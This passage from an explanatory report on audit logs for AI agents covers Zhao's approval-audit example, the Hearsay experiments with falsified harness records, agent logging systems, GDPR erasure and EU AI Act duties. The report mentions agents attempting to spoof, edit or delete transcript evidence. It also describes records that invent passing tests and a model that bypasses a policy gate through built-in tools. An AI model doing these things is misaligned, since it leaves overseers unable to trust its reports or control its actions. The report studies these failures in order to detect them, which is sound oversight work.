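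Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) proposes a more thorough change. Quantum-resistant signatures are large, and sending several with every certificate would slow browsing. Instead, an authority would sign one root covering perhaps millions of certificates, and each website would present a proof that its own certificate is included. The authority could not issue a working certificate without putting it in a public tree, so browsers would no longer have to accept a promise of inclusion instead of proof. Google intends to start with established log operators in early 2027 and to settle the requirements for other authorities before the third quarter. A hacked authority could still put a false certificate in the tree, and someone would still have to notice it.

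## Records of what agents did: integrity, completeness and the law

Chrome's rules give certificate authorities a strong reason to log the certificates they issue, but few agent actions depend on a log in this way. Emails and payments go through whether or not anyone records them, and the program that runs the agent often keeps the only detailed record. An auditor can use a hash chain or a Merkle tree to check whether anyone later changed that record, but not whether it was complete to begin with.

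### One claim, three writers

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a worked example to examine a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". The firm has an agent that summarises documents and emails them. Zhao made up the firm and its records for teaching, and no agent ran.

Nobody can check the claim as it stands, because it doesn't define approval or name a period. Zhao requires four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the question and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim then becomes that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

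Under P-7, each of these emails needs a grant, a permission that a signed-in person approved before the email left. The grant specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, so staff can approve a batch. The new claim is narrower than the original, because an agent that put a client's secrets in the body of an email with no attachment would not violate it.

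Three records bear on the claim, and each has a different writer:

| Record | Writer | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | What the agent reported doing |
| Grant log | The authorisation server, which issues permissions | What a person approved, and when |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every external email must pass | What left the firm |

The auditor finds the claim supported if the records include every email the claim covers and all of those emails complied. The auditor finds it contradicted if the records establish that even one did not comply. Otherwise, the auditor finds it undecidable and names the missing record.

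### Five states of the evidence

| What the auditor has | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings show what the agent could do, not what it did |
| All three records, which agree about one email | This email complied | The server logged approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery of the same attachment at 10:02:15 |
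| A confirmation from the agent's chat window, but no grant | Claim contradicted | P-7 requires a grant, and the server's log is complete |
| An email whose grant log disappeared in a storage migration | This email undecidable | A grant may have existed |
| A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Fourth email undecidable | A person may have sent it from the same account |

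The agent's own software wrote the chat confirmation that looks like an approval. Accepting it would let the agent confirm its own permission, which segregation of duties is meant to prevent.

Zhao argues that an auditor would be wrong to report a violation just because the grant log is lost and the surviving records show no approval, since the grant may have existed in March. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure. The fourth email would be easier to settle if the agent had its own account, which is one reason CISA advises logging AI under a separate identity.

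Even if the records support the claim that someone approved the email, they don't show whether that person understood it. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, and a log would have shown each approval as valid.

### Why a signature cannot reveal an omission

One unapproved email would contradict the claim, so supporting it requires evidence about every email. Zhao proves that the agent's own log cannot provide this evidence.

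Suppose the agent sends two approved emails and its log has two entries. If it also sends an unapproved third email and leaves it out of the log, the log has the same two entries. A rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

Signing the log doesn't show whether the agent made two deliveries or made three and left one out, because the agent signs the same two entries in both cases. Giving an outsider a copy of the latest hash doesn't help either, because the hash covers only those two entries. The gateway's log does distinguish the cases, because it contains any third delivery.

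The proof assumes that the gateway and the authorisation server keep accurate records outside the agent's control. It also assumes that the agent's side may omit actions from its log but never invents any. The next experiment shows that this second assumption is optimistic, but dropping it would only make the agent's log weaker evidence.

Numbering log entries solves part of the problem. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) discusses RFC 5848, an internet standard for signed log messages that can reveal when a message was lost on its way to the log. The standard does not specify which of a program's steps must produce a message, so a step that produces none leaves no gap in the numbering.

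### Twenty-eight false records

A harness is the program that runs an agent. It passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the record as well. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when a harness writes a false record from the start:

1. They took aider, a coding harness, and added a hash chain over its own record.
2. In 14 runs, they made aider leave the model's reply out of the record. In another 14, they made it add a sentence that the model had never written, such as a report that the tests had passed.
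3. Software outside the harness kept a second record, which they call a ledger. It logged every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed.
4. Two automatic checks compared the records. One looked for material that appeared only in the ledger, which meant that aider had omitted it. The other looked for material that appeared only in aider's record, which meant that aider had made it up.

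In all 28 runs, the hash chain verified and the comparison found the falsehood. The chain's result is to be expected, since a hash computed after a falsehood is recorded can only show whether the record was changed later. The comparison's perfect score is weaker evidence, because the researchers knew in advance what was false.

They therefore ran harder tests. In one, they fixed the rules for the comparison before making 84 new runs with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, which would mean 35 false alarms a day for a company with 1,000 daily runs.

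An earlier test suggests that the rules need tuning for each type of record. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions planned in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms involved one harmless condition, and adding more exceptions reduced the number of false alarms to one.

The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of its 28 runs lacked calls that the model had made, with no visible sign that anything was missing.

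Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. When records contained one careful alteration, two of three models each noticed 49% of the altered records. The third noticed 85%, but also called 42% of the unaltered records false. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37%.

If a harness falsifies tool output both in its own record and in what it sends to the model, the ledger's log of messages will contain the same false output. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed test results to passes, and the ledger's log of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The harness can still alter the last tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model. The ledger then shows only whether the process reported success.

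Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. As a check, the researchers obtained the model company's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger. In other cases, outside parties can provide a similar check, such as PocketOS's hosting company or the bank that an agent pays through.

Agents may also have reasons to interfere with their records. Brömme (2026) notes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that investigators of the July break-in at Hugging Face documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. A record kept inside the agents' own environment is therefore weak evidence of what they did. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

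### Three systems for agent logs

Developers have built several systems to fill this gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a detailed log that regularly publishes a hash on a blockchain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) combines a log with a policy gate on a separate machine. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) packages each run as a signed file that an investigator can replay.

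| System | What it records | Outside checkpoint | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Eight fields per action, including the proposal, approval, command and effect | Public blockchain, every 100 events in the main test | 48 millionths of a second per event, against 20 for a plain log |
| aiAuthZ | Every identity check and every decision to allow or deny | Optional copy of the latest hash in write-once storage or a public log | At most 30 millionths of a second per decision |
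| NovaFabric | Model calls, tool calls and their effects across a whole run | A trusted timestamp on each run | Intake limited to 61.6 requests a second |

The figures are not directly comparable, because one is for writing an event, one is for deciding on a request and one is for a server's capacity. But a model call takes seconds, so the time needed to write a log entry is rarely a good reason to skip it.

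The checkpoint helps detect some tampering that a hash chain alone cannot. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. It also never detected when an operator kept two conflicting versions of the log. The full system, which includes the checkpoint, detected both kinds of tampering.

Publishing checkpoints more often leaves an intruder less history to rewrite, but it costs more. If an agent produces one event a second, a checkpoint every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of history exposed. The researchers estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. A checkpoint every ten events cuts the exposure to ten seconds and costs ten times as much. For a company's internal audits, the researchers consider a hash chain in write-once storage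 sufficient. A blockchain is useful mainly when two organisations may have a dispute and have not agreed on a neutral record keeper.

All three systems can miss actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every expected call through its main tool interface, but only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence its test scenarios called for. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action, bypassing the gate. The gate's log would have passed verification even though it had no record of that action. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep every password on the gate's machine, so that a tool that bypasses the gate has no password to log in with.

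*Mandato* (2026), which describes a similar system, claims that an auditor can verify both integrity and completeness without trusting the operator. By Zhao's argument, this can be true only of the records the system created, so an auditor would still need other evidence that no action bypassed the system.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. The person who runs the agent should therefore not also control the key.

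### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

A log of emails or payments contains names, addresses and sometimes medical or financial details. European data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but deleting an entry would break the hash chain. The usual solution is to make the data unreadable and leave the chain alone:

1. The logging program encrypts the personal details with a key that it uses for only one person.
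2. It puts a hash of the encrypted text in the chain.
3. When that person is entitled to erasure, the company destroys the key and logs that it has done so.
4. The encrypted text and its hash still match, so the chain verifies, but nobody can read the details.

aiAuthZ uses a variation. It deletes the encrypted details themselves after a set period but keeps each row of the log. The chain still verifies because its hashes don't cover the encrypted text.

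Destroying a key to erase a record fails if someone can recreate the key. The Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying an event's key is useless while the batch key survives. By their formula, the master secret can also regenerate the batch key, so the company has to deal with the master secret too. Destroying a batch key erases every event in the batch, including those about other people. Using a separate random key for each person avoids both problems.

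Personal data may also sit outside the encrypted part. A second paper on NovaFabric, *NovaFabric* (2026), says the system's erasure command works only on runs recorded under the person's identifier and does not cover images or other media files. An earlier set of erasure commands reported success without doing anything. A company should test erasure by trying to read the data afterwards.

A hash can reveal short pieces of data, because anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash each one and look for a match in the log. To prevent this, the program can add a long random number to the address before hashing, then delete the number along with the key.

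Erasure also removes evidence. If the firm in Zhao's case destroyed the only copies of an email's recipient and attachment hash, an auditor could no longer match the email to a grant. The firm could do the matching before erasure and log the result, but it may have to keep the data while an investigation is under way. NovaFabric handles this with legal holds, but one active hold currently postpones every erasure in the system, including those for people with no connection to the investigation.

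Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because compliance depends on the country, how long the company keeps the data and whether the remaining information still identifies someone.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. They would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that pays office suppliers.

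| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system must do the same |

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. According to National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, Zhao gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

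The European Commission's *Article 12* mostly describes the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not require hashes, signatures or a second writer. A company could apparently comply with a log that only the agent's harness writes, although Dai and colleagues found that such logs can omit actions without any visible gap.

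The text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu and the European Commission's *Article 26* both set the six-month minimum and require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, though other laws may set a different period. Six months can be too short to investigate an incident. Anthropic did not find the January cybersecurity incident described earlier until August, and if it had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have lost that evidence. The test was probably outside these rules, but the same delay could occur in a system they cover.

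Compliance with Article 14 is harder to check from logs. A basic log may show that an action ran and that the rules permitted it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that such a log cannot show whether a person was able to intervene, because this depends on who had the authority to stop the action and how long they had. A log could record both facts. In the PocketOS case, the deletion took nine seconds, so the log would have shown that there was almost no time to react.

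### Rule 17a-4 and the draft standards

American stockbrokers face a more specific duty under the SEC's record-keeping rule, Rule 17a-4. An amendment adopted in 2022 lets them use audit trails instead of write-once storage. The rule requires firms to be able to recreate the original record, so it seems they can erase a record by destroying its encryption key only once they no longer have to keep that record.

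The rule protects only records that the firm has made. If an agent sent an order that never reached the firm's records, the audit trail could not be used to recreate it. The exchange's list of trades could reveal the missing order, much as the mail gateway revealed the fourth email.

Draft technical standards go further than the AI Act in some respects. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its September 2026 draft on identity for AI agents, known as AIMS, requires tamper-evident audit records, according to Zhao. Under the draft, a confirmation in a chat window is not authorisation by itself. But the minimum fields for an audit record include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a log that met this minimum might show that an agent sent an email but not to whom.

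An earlier draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), raises the question of whether the record of an agent's actions accurately reflects what it did. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them, and this one was due to expire on 19 November.

Zhao also examined two NIST drafts from the summer of 2026. AI 300-1 offers templates for documenting datasets and models but defers those for whole AI systems, so it has no standard place to describe an approval gate. AI 200-2 covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. If a company claims that its tests show an agent is safe, a good score may therefore not carry over to the system the company actually runs.

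Zhao recommends that standards tie each approval to the exact details of an action and name a second writer for every kind of consequential action. The second recommendation would do more to close the gap that the 28 false records exposed. It would also give another party data about the company's emails or payments, so Zhao suggests limiting the second writer's record to the fields needed for the check.

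### No record, no action

A log can also prevent harm, under the rule suggested earlier for irreversible payments that nothing goes ahead until its record is stored.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) builds this into a system for coding agents. The agent cannot open files or network connections itself and has to send each request to a program called a broker. The broker writes a signed record of the request before acting on it, and refuses the request if it cannot write the record. After acting on a request, it writes a second record with the result.

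If the second write fails, the action has already happened and the broker cannot undo it. The log then contains a request with no result, which someone has to investigate. For a payment, the safe response is to ask the bank whether it went through before trying again, since an automatic retry could pay the same invoice twice.

The broker took a median of 4 milliseconds to handle a request that did nothing. In these measurements, it did not wait for each record to be written to disk before continuing, so a power cut could erase the record of an action that had just happened. Waiting would take longer, but the delay is probably worth it for large payments.

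Outages are the larger drawback. A logging service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, and the company could make no payments during those hours. The company could apply the rule only to irreversible actions, or keep two logging services in different places and accept a record from either.

The broker can enforce the rule only on requests that reach it. The party that completes the action is better placed to enforce the rule because every route to the action goes through that party. In the email case, Zhao suggests that the mail gateway check for a grant before delivering anything. The email with only a chat confirmation would then never have left the firm. If the grant log was unavailable, the gateway would hold the email until staff restored the log, which would delay the email but avoid a gap in the firm's evidence. The unexplained fourth email would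 also have needed a grant, whether the agent or a person had sent it.
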